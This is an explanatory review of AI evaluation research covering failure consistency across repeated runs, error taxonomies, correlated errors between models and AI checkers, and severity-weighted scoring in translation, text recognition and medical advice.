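The best five models get 96% to 98% of single runs right but complete only 80.5% to 92.4% of families without a failure. This is largely because each family has 16 chances to fail, and one failure fails the whole family. For the same reason, small differences between models on single runs become larger on families. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single runs and by 29.4 points on families. Refusals account for 4.4 of those 29.4 points, because refusing one harmless question also fails the whole family.

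The number 16 is also a choice, and a test with more runs or more variants would give lower scores. Pass@1 is the relevant score for someone who asks a question once, while the family score matters more to a company that automates a task and runs it many times without checking the results.

The scores are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The 95% interval is ± 4.3 points for GPT-6.2 Astra's family score and ± 5.2 for GPT-6.2 Sol's. Kelly and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling whole families to account for clustering within them. The intervals overlap, so they don't show which model is more consistent, although a family-by-family comparison might.

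### Which failures come back

If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were spread at random over its runs, it would complete about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It completed 92.4%, so its failures must be concentrated in fewer families than they would be by chance.

The table also shows that failures cluster mostly within repeated runs of the same prompt. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass^4 on single prompts is 97.5%. If the four prompts in a family failed independently, the family score would be 0.975⁴, or 90.4%. So about 20 of the 22 points between 70% and 92.4% arise because repeated runs of one prompt tend to give the same result, and only about two arise because related prompts fail together.

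Retrying hardly helps this model, whose pass@4 (97.9%) is almost the same as its pass@1 (97.8%). It failed about 73 of its 3,264 runs, and most of those failures appear to come from around 11 prompts that it failed all six times.

Such persistent failures could also come from faulty answer keys. Another AI model reviewed the answers marked wrong for all 18 models and judged that 3% of them, or about 0.3% of all runs, might be correct or defensible. If the faulty prompts affected every model equally, they would account for roughly a seventh of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures.

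Most models have a larger share of intermittent failures. On average over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model failed six times out of six, and the other half from prompts it failed between one and five times. Models with similar accuracy can differ in how consistently they fail. Claude Sonnet 5, an older model that Kelly and colleagues ran for reference, got 66.6% of single runs right, compared with 68.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Yet it completed 32.9% of families, while the Gemini model completed 18.6%. With four tries at each prompt, the Gemini model solves 83.6% of prompts and Claude Sonnet 5 solves 76.2%.

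A model's failure on one prompt is a weak predictor of failure on the others in the same family. For the top 12 models, the correlation between results within a family was only 0.09 to 0.20. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models failed at all, it failed on just one prompt and got the other three right in all six runs. An evaluator who tests a single wording of each task will therefore miss many of the failures. The prompts in a family also differ in details that affect the results. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed runs.

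Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of underlying ability, because the models solve almost every family at least once. But one success in 16 runs, on any of four prompts, is an easy standard to meet. GPT-6.2 Astra reaches 100% on that measure even though it got some individual prompts wrong every time. For example, it can count objects in some pictures, but the result doesn't show that it can count them in the picture it always gets wrong.

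### What more reasoning changes

Many current models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Kelly and colleagues ran the same models at low and high settings. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score rose from 74.3% to 92.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. GPT-6 Astra gained only 2.5 points, and Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both settings.

Extra reasoning made GPT-6.2 Astra much more consistent on prompts it could already solve sometimes, but didn't reduce the share it failed in all four runs. On single prompts, the share it solved in all four runs (pass^4) rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. The share it solved at least once (pass@4) was 97.9% at both settings, so it still failed about 2% of prompts in every run.

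The gains also depend on the type of task. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. A model can catch a calculation error by checking its steps, but more reasoning may not help if it has misread the picture.

A low reasoning setting can give most of the benefit of a high one. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 8.0% of families with no reasoning, 36.6% at the low setting and 44.7% at the high setting.

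### Prompts chosen because models fail them

Humanity's First Exam includes only prompts that some model failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's failure rate of 2.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often it gets easy questions wrong in everyday use, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. If they had tried ten candidate prompts for each one they kept, and GPT-6.2 Astra would pass all the rejected ones, its failure rate over all the candidates would be only 0.22%. That figure wouldn't describe everyday use either, because the writers were looking for questions that models get wrong. Real requests can also be longer, vaguer and harder than anything in the exam, so the everyday failure rate could be higher or lower than 2.2%.

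The researchers defend the scores by noting that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting prompts. This reduces one source of bias. If a prompt enters the test because a model failed it once by bad luck, the test overstates how prone that model is to fail. The researchers didn't use the newer models' failures when they first chose the prompts. But they did use outputs from evaluated models in the later audit and in deciding which variant to drop, which was sometimes the one that models passed most often. The newer models may also share weaknesses with the older ones on the panel, so a test built from the older models' failures could still be unusually hard for them. The researchers also note that models do about equally well on seeds and variants, but this is weak evidence here because both kinds of prompt had to make a model fail.

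The selection also makes progress look faster than it was. GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, gets 84.5% of single runs right, compared with 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of that difference may exist only because the prompts were selected partly based on GPT-5.5's failures.

The balance between persistent and intermittent failures depends on the filter. Each seed had 20 chances to produce a failure (five models with four runs each). A prompt that one model always fails was certain to pass the filter, while one that every model fails once in 1,000 runs had only a 2% chance. The exam therefore contains few of the rare, random failures that might matter most to a company handling millions of requests.

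Failures tend to recur on the same items even when the items aren't selected this way. Zhou and colleagues chose recent programming problems without checking whether any model failed them, and most of the problems still gave the same result in all five runs.

To estimate an everyday error rate, evaluators need a random sample of real user requests. If the true rate is around 2%, they can measure it to within half a percentage point by running about 3,000 unrelated requests once each.

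## What kinds of mistake are they, and do other models and people make them too?

A failure rate doesn't show a developer what to fix. A model that gets 2% of questions wrong because it misreads pictures needs a different remedy from one that gets 2% wrong because it leaves out part of the answer. To tell these problems apart, researchers do error analysis, which means reading failures and sorting them by cause.

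### Labelling failures by hand

The researchers draw a random sample of failures, write a definition for each category, and have at least two people independently label every failure. The sample should be random because the most memorable failures are often unusual. It also has to be fairly large. If 20 of 100 sampled failures are arithmetic slips, the 95% confidence interval for their share of all failures runs from about 12% to 28%.

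The next step is to measure how well the labellers agree. Suppose each of them calls 80 of 100 failures "reasoning" and 20 "knowledge", and they agree on 84. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

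Here κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A low value often means that the categories overlap, in which case the researchers rewrite the definitions and label again.

The MMLU-Pro paper, for example, includes a hand-labelled analysis of GPT-4o's mistakes on the test. It attributes 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation and 4% to misunderstanding the question. The remaining 10% fall outside these categories. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cites this analysis and tries to automate the labelling so that it can cover many models and subjects at once.

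### How ErrorMap sorts failures

ErrorMap is a procedure in which a language model does the reading and labelling. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the analyst. It works in five steps:

1. Collect the material. For each failed run, the analyst receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, the failed response and up to three correct responses from other models.
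2. Compare the responses. The analyst lists what a correct answer needs, then checks the failed response for each requirement and quotes the relevant passage.
3. Find the first major error and give it a short label. Later errors often follow from the first one.
4. Group the labels. A model reads them in batches of up to 500, proposes at most 25 categories, revises the list with each new batch and reviews it at the end.
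5. Assign every failure to one category. The last two steps can then repeat inside each category to produce subcategories.

One item asks for all positive whole numbers that solve a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The three solutions are the different orderings of 10, 10 and 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three in its working but gave only (1, 10, 10) as its final answer. The analyst labelled this "Incomplete solution set", and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use it to illustrate a larger category, missing required elements.

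ErrorAtlas is the set of categories that came out of a large run of this procedure. It covers 83 models and 35 datasets, including tests of medicine, tables, programming and tool use. The researchers sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in total, and obtained 17 categories. The table shows the eight most common, with their shares on three tests that demand a lot of reasoning:

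| Category | All 35 datasets | MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | under 1% |
| Irrelevant content | 7.1% | under 1% |
| Factual error | 5.7% | 3% |

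The figures for all 35 datasets appear to be averages over datasets or models, not shares of all failures pooled. The three reasoning tests alone contain 947 logical errors, which would already be 13% of 7,000. The weighting therefore affects which kind of error looks most common, just as it affects an accuracy score.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that about 44% of the errors on the three reasoning tests were not mainly errors of reasoning. But half of that 44% are computation errors, which ErrorAtlas defines to include "faulty derivations". One of its examples is a model that used a formula for dividing space with planes when the formula's conditions did not hold, which many mathematicians would call bad reasoning. Excluding computation errors lowers the figure to about 22%.

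Shares of errors can also mislead when models have different error rates. Suppose Model A fails 10% of items and half of its errors are factual, while Model B fails 4% and three-quarters of its errors are factual. Model B has the larger share of factual errors but makes them on only 3% of items, compared with 5% for Model A. Someone choosing between models should compare errors of each type per item attempted.

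### How far to trust the labels

Most of the validation of ErrorMap relied on another AI model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 89% to 94% of the analyst's diagnoses. In a separate test, Qwen saw a failure with two category names, the assigned one and another drawn at random, and picked the assigned one 91% to 93% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. A random alternative is usually easy to rule out, as when the choice is between "computation error" and "inappropriate refusal", so the test shows little about whether the analyst can tell a computation error from a logical one.

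The researchers also reworded the analyst's instructions and compared the new labels with the old. In a hand check of 100 pairs of labels, 75 pairs differed only in wording or level of detail, and the other 25 named different errors. Some failures can reasonably be described in more than one way. For example, a model that writes that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome may have a fact wrong or may have confused the roles of two molecules. But if a quarter of the labels name a different error when the instructions are reworded, one label is weak evidence of what went wrong in a particular failure.

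The categories are more stable. Repeating the analysis with a larger sample and reworded instructions reproduced 88% of them, but using a smaller model and half the original sample reproduced only 52%. ErrorMap's breakdown of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro also resembled the one made by hand. That comparison is encouraging but limited, because two analysts can report similar totals while disagreeing about many individual failures.

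The analyst generally treats the reference answer as correct, so it can count a fault in the test as a model's error. One medical question was "what does tasmar contain". GPT-4o named the active ingredient, tolcapone, and explained what the drug is for. The reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients, such as talc and titanium dioxide, so the analyst recorded that GPT-4o had omitted a required list, though a patient might have preferred GPT-4o's answer.

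Many of the models are also old. Those that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues name include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B, all from 2024. The shares in the table are therefore a poor guide to how late-2026 models fail, though the categories may still be useful.

### Grouping items by which models pass them

In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) records which models pass each item and groups items with similar patterns, without asking why a response failed. A grammar question and a programming task go in the same group if the same five models fail both.

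Saban collected 2,664 items from six benchmarks, with results from 18 models, and kept the 1,253 items that at least one of four leading models failed. The procedure represents each item by its 18 results, while also giving a small weight to the meaning of its text. It produced 25 groups, most of which contained items from more than one benchmark.

To test whether the groups are useful, Saban left out one model at a time, built the groups from the other 17, and tried to identify the missing model's weakest groups from a few items. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the estimated order of weaknesses matches the true order and about 0 if the two are unrelated. With 50 items, τ averaged 0.81 when they were spread over the groups, 0.64 when they were spread evenly over the benchmarks, and 0.34 when they were chosen at random. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.81 means about 90% of pairs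 of groups are in the right order, and 0.34 means 67%.

The missing model's weaknesses were also fairly predictable without testing it. Saban used the failures of the most similar other model as the forecast. Given one group that the missing model mostly fails and one that it mostly passes, this forecast ranks them correctly about 88% of the time (an AUC of 0.88).

The advantage of Saban's method over other ways of choosing items disappears with larger samples. At 100 items, spreading them over the benchmarks did slightly better (0.76 against 0.74). The test also favours Saban's method, because the test's "true" order of weaknesses ranks the same groups that the method samples from.

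Some of the failures look doubtful too. All four leading models failed the same 836 items, and 809 of those came from two benchmarks, MMLU and a set of basic Python problems called MBPP. All four failed 71% of the MMLU questions and 91% of the MBPP problems in the collection. Both tests are old and easy for leading models, so a scoring fault is a more likely explanation than a shared weakness. Someone still has to read the responses to check, because passes and failures alone can't distinguish the two.

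### What went wrong in Humanity's First Exam

In the more recent Humanity's First Exam, which asks short and easy questions, 95% of failed runs were wrong answers. To find their causes, Kelly and colleagues collected all 1,492 cases in which a model answered a prompt wrongly at least once. Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong response from each case and chose its main cause. The researchers assumed that a model's other wrong answers to the same prompt had the same cause.

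Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In 31% of all wrong answers, the model misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and in 23% it miscounted objects. Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16% of the cases.

Any ranking of error types depends on what the tests cover. The 73% share for perception errors partly reflects the exam's content, since 58% of its prompts include an image. But perception errors can only occur on those prompts, so they must have led to wrong answers at least about twice as often as prompts without images. ErrorAtlas, by contrast, has no category for visual perception.

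In 40% of the cases, the answer was nearly right, either off by one or with a single wrong element. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle even though the exam had changed its key condition. The smallest models made 111 of the 132 slips in simple text procedures. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result and then gave a different final answer.

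Kelly and colleagues repeated the labelling with a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon. The two judges chose the same cause in 84% of cases, with a κ of 0.81. The labellers in the earlier example also agreed in 84% of cases, but their κ was only 0.5. The exam's judges had a higher κ because they had more causes to choose from and would have agreed by chance only about 16% of the time.

The researchers spot-checked the labels, but no human annotators validated them. Both judges were also among the 18 models in the exam, and both have trouble with images. A judge can tell from the reference answer that a count is wrong, but not whether the model overlooked a hidden key or counted one twice. If both judges misread images in similar ways, they could agree on the wrong explanation.

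### Do models fail the same items?

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures whether two observers fail the same items by applying Cohen's kappa to their right and wrong answers, and calls the result error consistency. Two observers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong.

Suppose Models E and F are each 90% accurate on 1,000 items and agree on 94% of them. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Error consistency is therefore (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. The full results must look like this:

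| | Model F right | Model F wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model E right | 870 | 30 |
| Model E wrong | 30 | 70 |

The two models make 100 errors each and share 70 of them, compared with the 10 expected by chance. The 94% agreement alone doesn't show this, because most of it comes from easy items that both models get right.

Error consistency has two drawbacks. It can't reach 1 if the models differ in accuracy; for two models with accuracies of 90% and 80%, the maximum is 0.62. It also doesn't measure whether the models give the same wrong answer.

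*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

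Faulty answer keys may explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes. When a key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer appear to share a mistake, and such items make up a growing share of failures as models improve. Tempting wrong options would have a similar effect even if the test had no faults.

Later studies have found the same pattern on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model (90.5%). At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The study presents this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer, but 15 random guessers would do as well on questions with four options, with a 98.7% chance that at least one is right.

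In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. The study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research.

In Humanity's First Exam, models from different companies also tended to fail on the same wording of a task. When at least three models failed a family of four prompts, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average. That share would have been 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt.

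### Using one model to check another

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another's work. Suppose the 1,000 items above are true-or-false questions, and Model F checks Model E by answering them too and flagging any disagreement. Model F catches 30 of Model E's 100 errors and misses the 70 that both models make. It also raises 30 false alarms, on items that only Model F gets wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

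shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The p₁p₂ term is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from correlation. For Models E and F, whose errors have a correlation of 0.67, the formula gives 1% + 6% = 7%, or 70 items in 1,000.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often pairs of models accept the same false claim, using 15 open-weight models and five datasets. They took each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. With probes, a second model's disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes. The probes shared fewer errors than the yes-or-no answers, almost entirely because they were more accurate.

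A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different company or model family. In one set of these tests, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but their shared error rate was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type of probe, the shared error rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% against 8.4%).

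The formula shows why the gain is small. If both models are wrong 20% of the time, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the shared error rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting both error rates to 15% lowers the shared error rate to 6.8%. An evaluator will often do better with a clearly more accurate checker than with a slightly more independent one.

Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem either. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) gives their combined worth as

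effective independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which a panel of nine AI judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes. That corresponds to a φ of about 0.39, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes (1/0.39). A unanimous verdict from such a panel is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges.

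Correlated errors also distort comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues used models as judges, with each judge's answers serving as the answer key for the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

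Evaluators can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the written answers, depending on the dataset. It can't detect the rest, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

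These results describe models that judge claims without help. A checker with a reliable answer key, or one that can run a program and look at the output, has evidence that doesn't depend on what the two models have in common. When the checker has only its own judgement, evaluators should have people label a random sample of the cases it approved to estimate how many errors it misses.

### What people find hard

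People might be better than other models at checking a model's answers if people and models make mistakes on different tasks. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models on the exam's main types of task. The people, who had no calculators, were least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and most accurate on vision (84%). The order was reversed for the models, from 98% on mathematics down to 83% on vision.

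The reversal also holds for narrower skills. Across 19 of them, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest skills, but were two of the easiest for people. People's mistakes were often careless. When the exam asked about an event that never happened, three of four participants named a real treaty.

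The percentages for people and models aren't comparable, because people attempted all 315 candidate seed prompts while the model scores cover only the 136 that were kept. However, the five models used in writing the prompts showed the same order on all 315. The selection of prompts may also have exaggerated the reversal. Every prompt had to make some model fail, and the writers may have had to make the mathematics prompts fiddlier than the vision prompts to achieve this, which would have made the mathematics harder for people too.

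Research on image recognition also finds that people and models fail on different items. In *LAION-C* (2025), error consistency between people and vision models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Such figures need a human baseline, because people also differ from each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found an average of 0.49 between pairs of people, with individual pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. *HumanVQA* (2026), a test of questions about images, reports about 0.4 for the models closest to people. Each person's consistency with the rest of the group was 0.63 when they could take their time and knew the question beforehand, so disagreement among people doesn't explain the gap.

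Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *COGGYM*, giving 50 language models 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning. Many of the questions, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident, have no correct answer. They therefore measured how closely each model's average responses followed people's, using R², which is 1 for a perfect linear match. The best models reached 0.59 on text and 0.43 on video, compared with 0.93 and 0.92 between two halves of the human participants. Newer and larger models matched people more closely, but they found that this match has improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and programming.

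These differences make it risky for people to judge a model by their own sense of what is easy. In Humanity's First Exam, models scored no higher on the seed prompts that all four people solved (89%) than on those that only three solved (93%).

The same differences make human reviewers useful. Suppose a person is also 90% accurate on the 1,000 true-or-false questions but has an error consistency of 0.4 with Model E. The person would make 46 of Model E's 100 errors and expose the other 54, compared with the 30 that Model F exposes.

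## How bad are the mistakes?

An error rate counts a wrong drug dose and a miscounted coffee mug as one failure each. To compare the damage two models would do, evaluators also need the severity of each mistake, meaning how much harm it would cause if someone acted on it. The usual way to combine the two is

risk per answer = probability of a mistake × expected severity of a mistake

Suppose each model gives 1,000 answers. Model A makes 40 minor errors, while Model B makes eight minor errors and two critical ones, so their error rates are 4% and 1%. If a minor error has a severity of 1 and a critical error has a severity of w, Model A's risk is 40 points per 1,000 answers and Model B's is 8 + 2w. Model B therefore has the higher risk if w is more than 16.

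Of the published weights for a critical error, some are below 16 and some above. The suggested weight is 10 in MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a widely used framework for scoring translations, according to *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation of User-generated Content?* (2024). *LQM* (2026), a metric based on MQM, uses 25.

| Weight of a critical error | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
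|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a plain count) | 40 | 10 | A |
| 10 | 40 | 28 | A |
| 16 | 40 | 40 | Equal |
| 25 | 40 | 58 | B |

Each model makes the same mistakes in every row. The ranking depends on a judgement about how many minor errors are as bad as one critical error, so evaluators should publish their weights along with the number of errors at each severity level. Readers who disagree with the weights can then recalculate the totals.

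### How severity scales are built

*The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes how an organisation builds an MQM score. The organisation first chooses which types of error matter to it, such as omissions or wrong terms, and gives each type a weight. It also sets a multiplier for each severity level. Evaluators then mark every error in a sample of text with a type and a severity, and a formula turns the resulting penalties into a score.

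The European Parliament's translation service uses a scale of this kind. The Directorate-General for Translation's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) defines a minor error as one that doesn't affect whether people can use or understand the text. A major error does affect this, and a critical error makes the text unfit for use. The multipliers are 50, 150 and 1,500, and the formula is

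mark = 100 − 100 × total penalty / number of characters

If the error type has a weight of 1, a sample of 1,500 characters loses 3.3 points for a minor error, 10 for a major error, and all 100 for a critical error, however good the rest of the sample is. A sample of 15,000 characters loses only 10 points for the same critical error.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used MQM to compare machine and human translations of news. It gave a minor error a weight of 1, a major error 5 and a completely garbled passage 25. Of ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations, one by a human translator had the most penalty points for minor errors but ranked second overall because it had few major errors. DeepMind's system had the second-fewest points for minor errors but ranked eighth.

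Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking with an ability to tell the systems apart. They didn't base the weight on a measurement of harm. A stable ranking is useful, but it isn't evidence that readers would accept five minor errors to avoid one major error.

Engineers use a different method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways a product or process could fail, then scores each one for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* describes the version used in health care, in which the team usually scores each factor out of 10 and multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number".

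Multiplying the scores can hide the worst failures. The trade magazine Quality Digest compares a failure that scores 10 for severity, 8 for probability and 3 for detection with one that scores 3, 8 and 10. Both have a risk priority number of 240, although the first can kill a customer and the second causes at most a minor annoyance. Engineers already had a rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, whatever its risk priority number. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN) Scores?*, a new car-industry handbook replaced the number in 2019 with a table of three priority levels, in which severity has the most influence on the level.

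### Mistakes that a reader can repair

Researchers also weight errors by severity in text recognition, which turns an image of a page into text. The standard measure is the character error rate (CER), the number of wrong, missing or extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) gives two examples of a single wrong character. One system writes "strategicallv" for "strategically", which any reader can correct. Another changes the agency acronym AGFD to ACFD, an error that a reader can't detect from the line alone.

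Nguyen and Zang replace the count of errors with a sum of severities, each between 0 and 1:

severity-weighted error rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_q) / number of characters

An AI judge reads each error in the context of its line and rates its severity on a five-level scale, from a cosmetic slip to false text that reads perfectly. One system made six errors in a 35-character line, an ordinary error rate of 17.1%. The six severities added up to 1.90, which divided by 35 gives a weighted error rate of 5.4%.

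The researchers then showed readers pairs of transcriptions that the ordinary and weighted rates had ranked in opposite orders. They compared the weighted rate with a stronger alternative, a character error rate that ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. English readers' preferences matched the weighted rate on 71% of pairs and the alternative on 58%. The figures for Chinese were 78% and 60%, but in Vietnamese the two matched equally well. On a broader set of transcriptions, the alternative matched readers' ratings at least as well as the weighted rate. Nguyen and Zang therefore keep the simpler measure as the overall score and use severity to decide which errors to check first.

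The scale measures how hard a mistake is to notice and repair, which is closer to the detection score in FMEA than to its severity score. A wrong name could therefore get the top rating on either a party invitation or a surgical consent form, even though it could do far more harm on the consent form.

### Potential harm in medical advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) rated mistakes by the harm they could do to a patient. They started with real consultations at Stanford in which a primary-care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. They changed details to protect the patients, kept 100 cases from ten specialties, and added 1,000 altered versions to test whether irrelevant details change a model's advice.

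The researchers compiled 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is a harm of omission. A rating of 3 or less means a doctor should not take it, so recommending it is a harm of commission. Errors on actions rated 9 or 1 are severe, those on actions rated 8 or 2 are moderate, and those on actions rated 7 or 3 are mild. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors' ratings put it at that level; otherwise it dropped one level.

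In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. The study presents GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger of the two.

In tests run mostly in May and June 2026, Wu and colleagues compared 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so testing only for dangerous recommendations would have missed most of them.

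The researchers also scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. Doing nothing can only cause harms of omission, so only 37% of cases had an action that would be severely harmful to leave out. This makes the worst model's rate of 24.6% look worse, because if four-fifths of those cases involved an omission, the model missed a vital action in about half of the cases that had one.

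For the overall score, Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a doctor should take five actions in a case, and leaving them out would cause one severe, one moderate and three mild harms, with a total weight of 35. A model that recommends everything except the most important action covers four of the five, but its weighted coverage is 11/35, or 31%. A model that recommends the most important action and two of the mild ones covers three of the five, but its weighted coverage is 26/35, or 74%. The full score combines this coverage with a similar measure of how many of the model's recommendations were appropriate. As in translation, the researchers chose the weights because they gave a stable ranking, so the 24 doesn't mean a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

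The severe-harm rates could be too low or too high. Requiring all three doctors to agree lowers them. But the AI grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The cases were also unusually puzzling, and no patient received the advice. The comparison between models is more reliable, since leaving out any one category of action changed the rankings little.

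### Doctors with and without AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study to see whether AI helps doctors with the same cases. In the study, 101 generalist doctors in the United States each wrote plans for six cases. They had no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two.

Doctors' plans scored modestly higher when they were allowed to use AI, but still below those of leading models working alone. Chat records showed that the doctors often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 did. Doctors who actually used AI outscored those who didn't by more than the gain from being allowed to use it, but they had chosen to use it, so they may have differed in other ways.

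### Do equally accurate models make equally serious mistakes?

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models with the same error rate differ in how serious their errors are. It gave 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models. Pairs of AI judges rated each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication, such as an invented court case), in steps of 0.5.

Wang borrowed a summary from earthquake research. If N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, then

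log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

The constant a reflects the total number of errors, and the slope b shows how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. Errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity when b is 1, and about three times rarer when b is 0.5. Wang compared all 210 pairs of models. With scores from people, 85 pairs had error rates within five percentage points of each other but 95% confidence intervals for b that did not overlap. With scores from the AI judges, 31 pairs did.

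The study's main example doesn't support its conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had error rates of about 59%, with slopes of 0.66 and 1.12, which suggests that a larger share of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors are severe. But the AI judges gave a severity of 3 or more to 4,261 answers per million from DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4,260 per million from Ministral-14B. The slopes differ largely because, in the full results, Wang's method fitted DeepSeek-V3.2's slope to all its errors and Ministral-14B's only to errors with a severity of 2.5 or more. Applying Wang's formula to the published counts from 2.5 upwards for both models gives slopes of 0.93 and 1.12, which cuts the gap by more than half.

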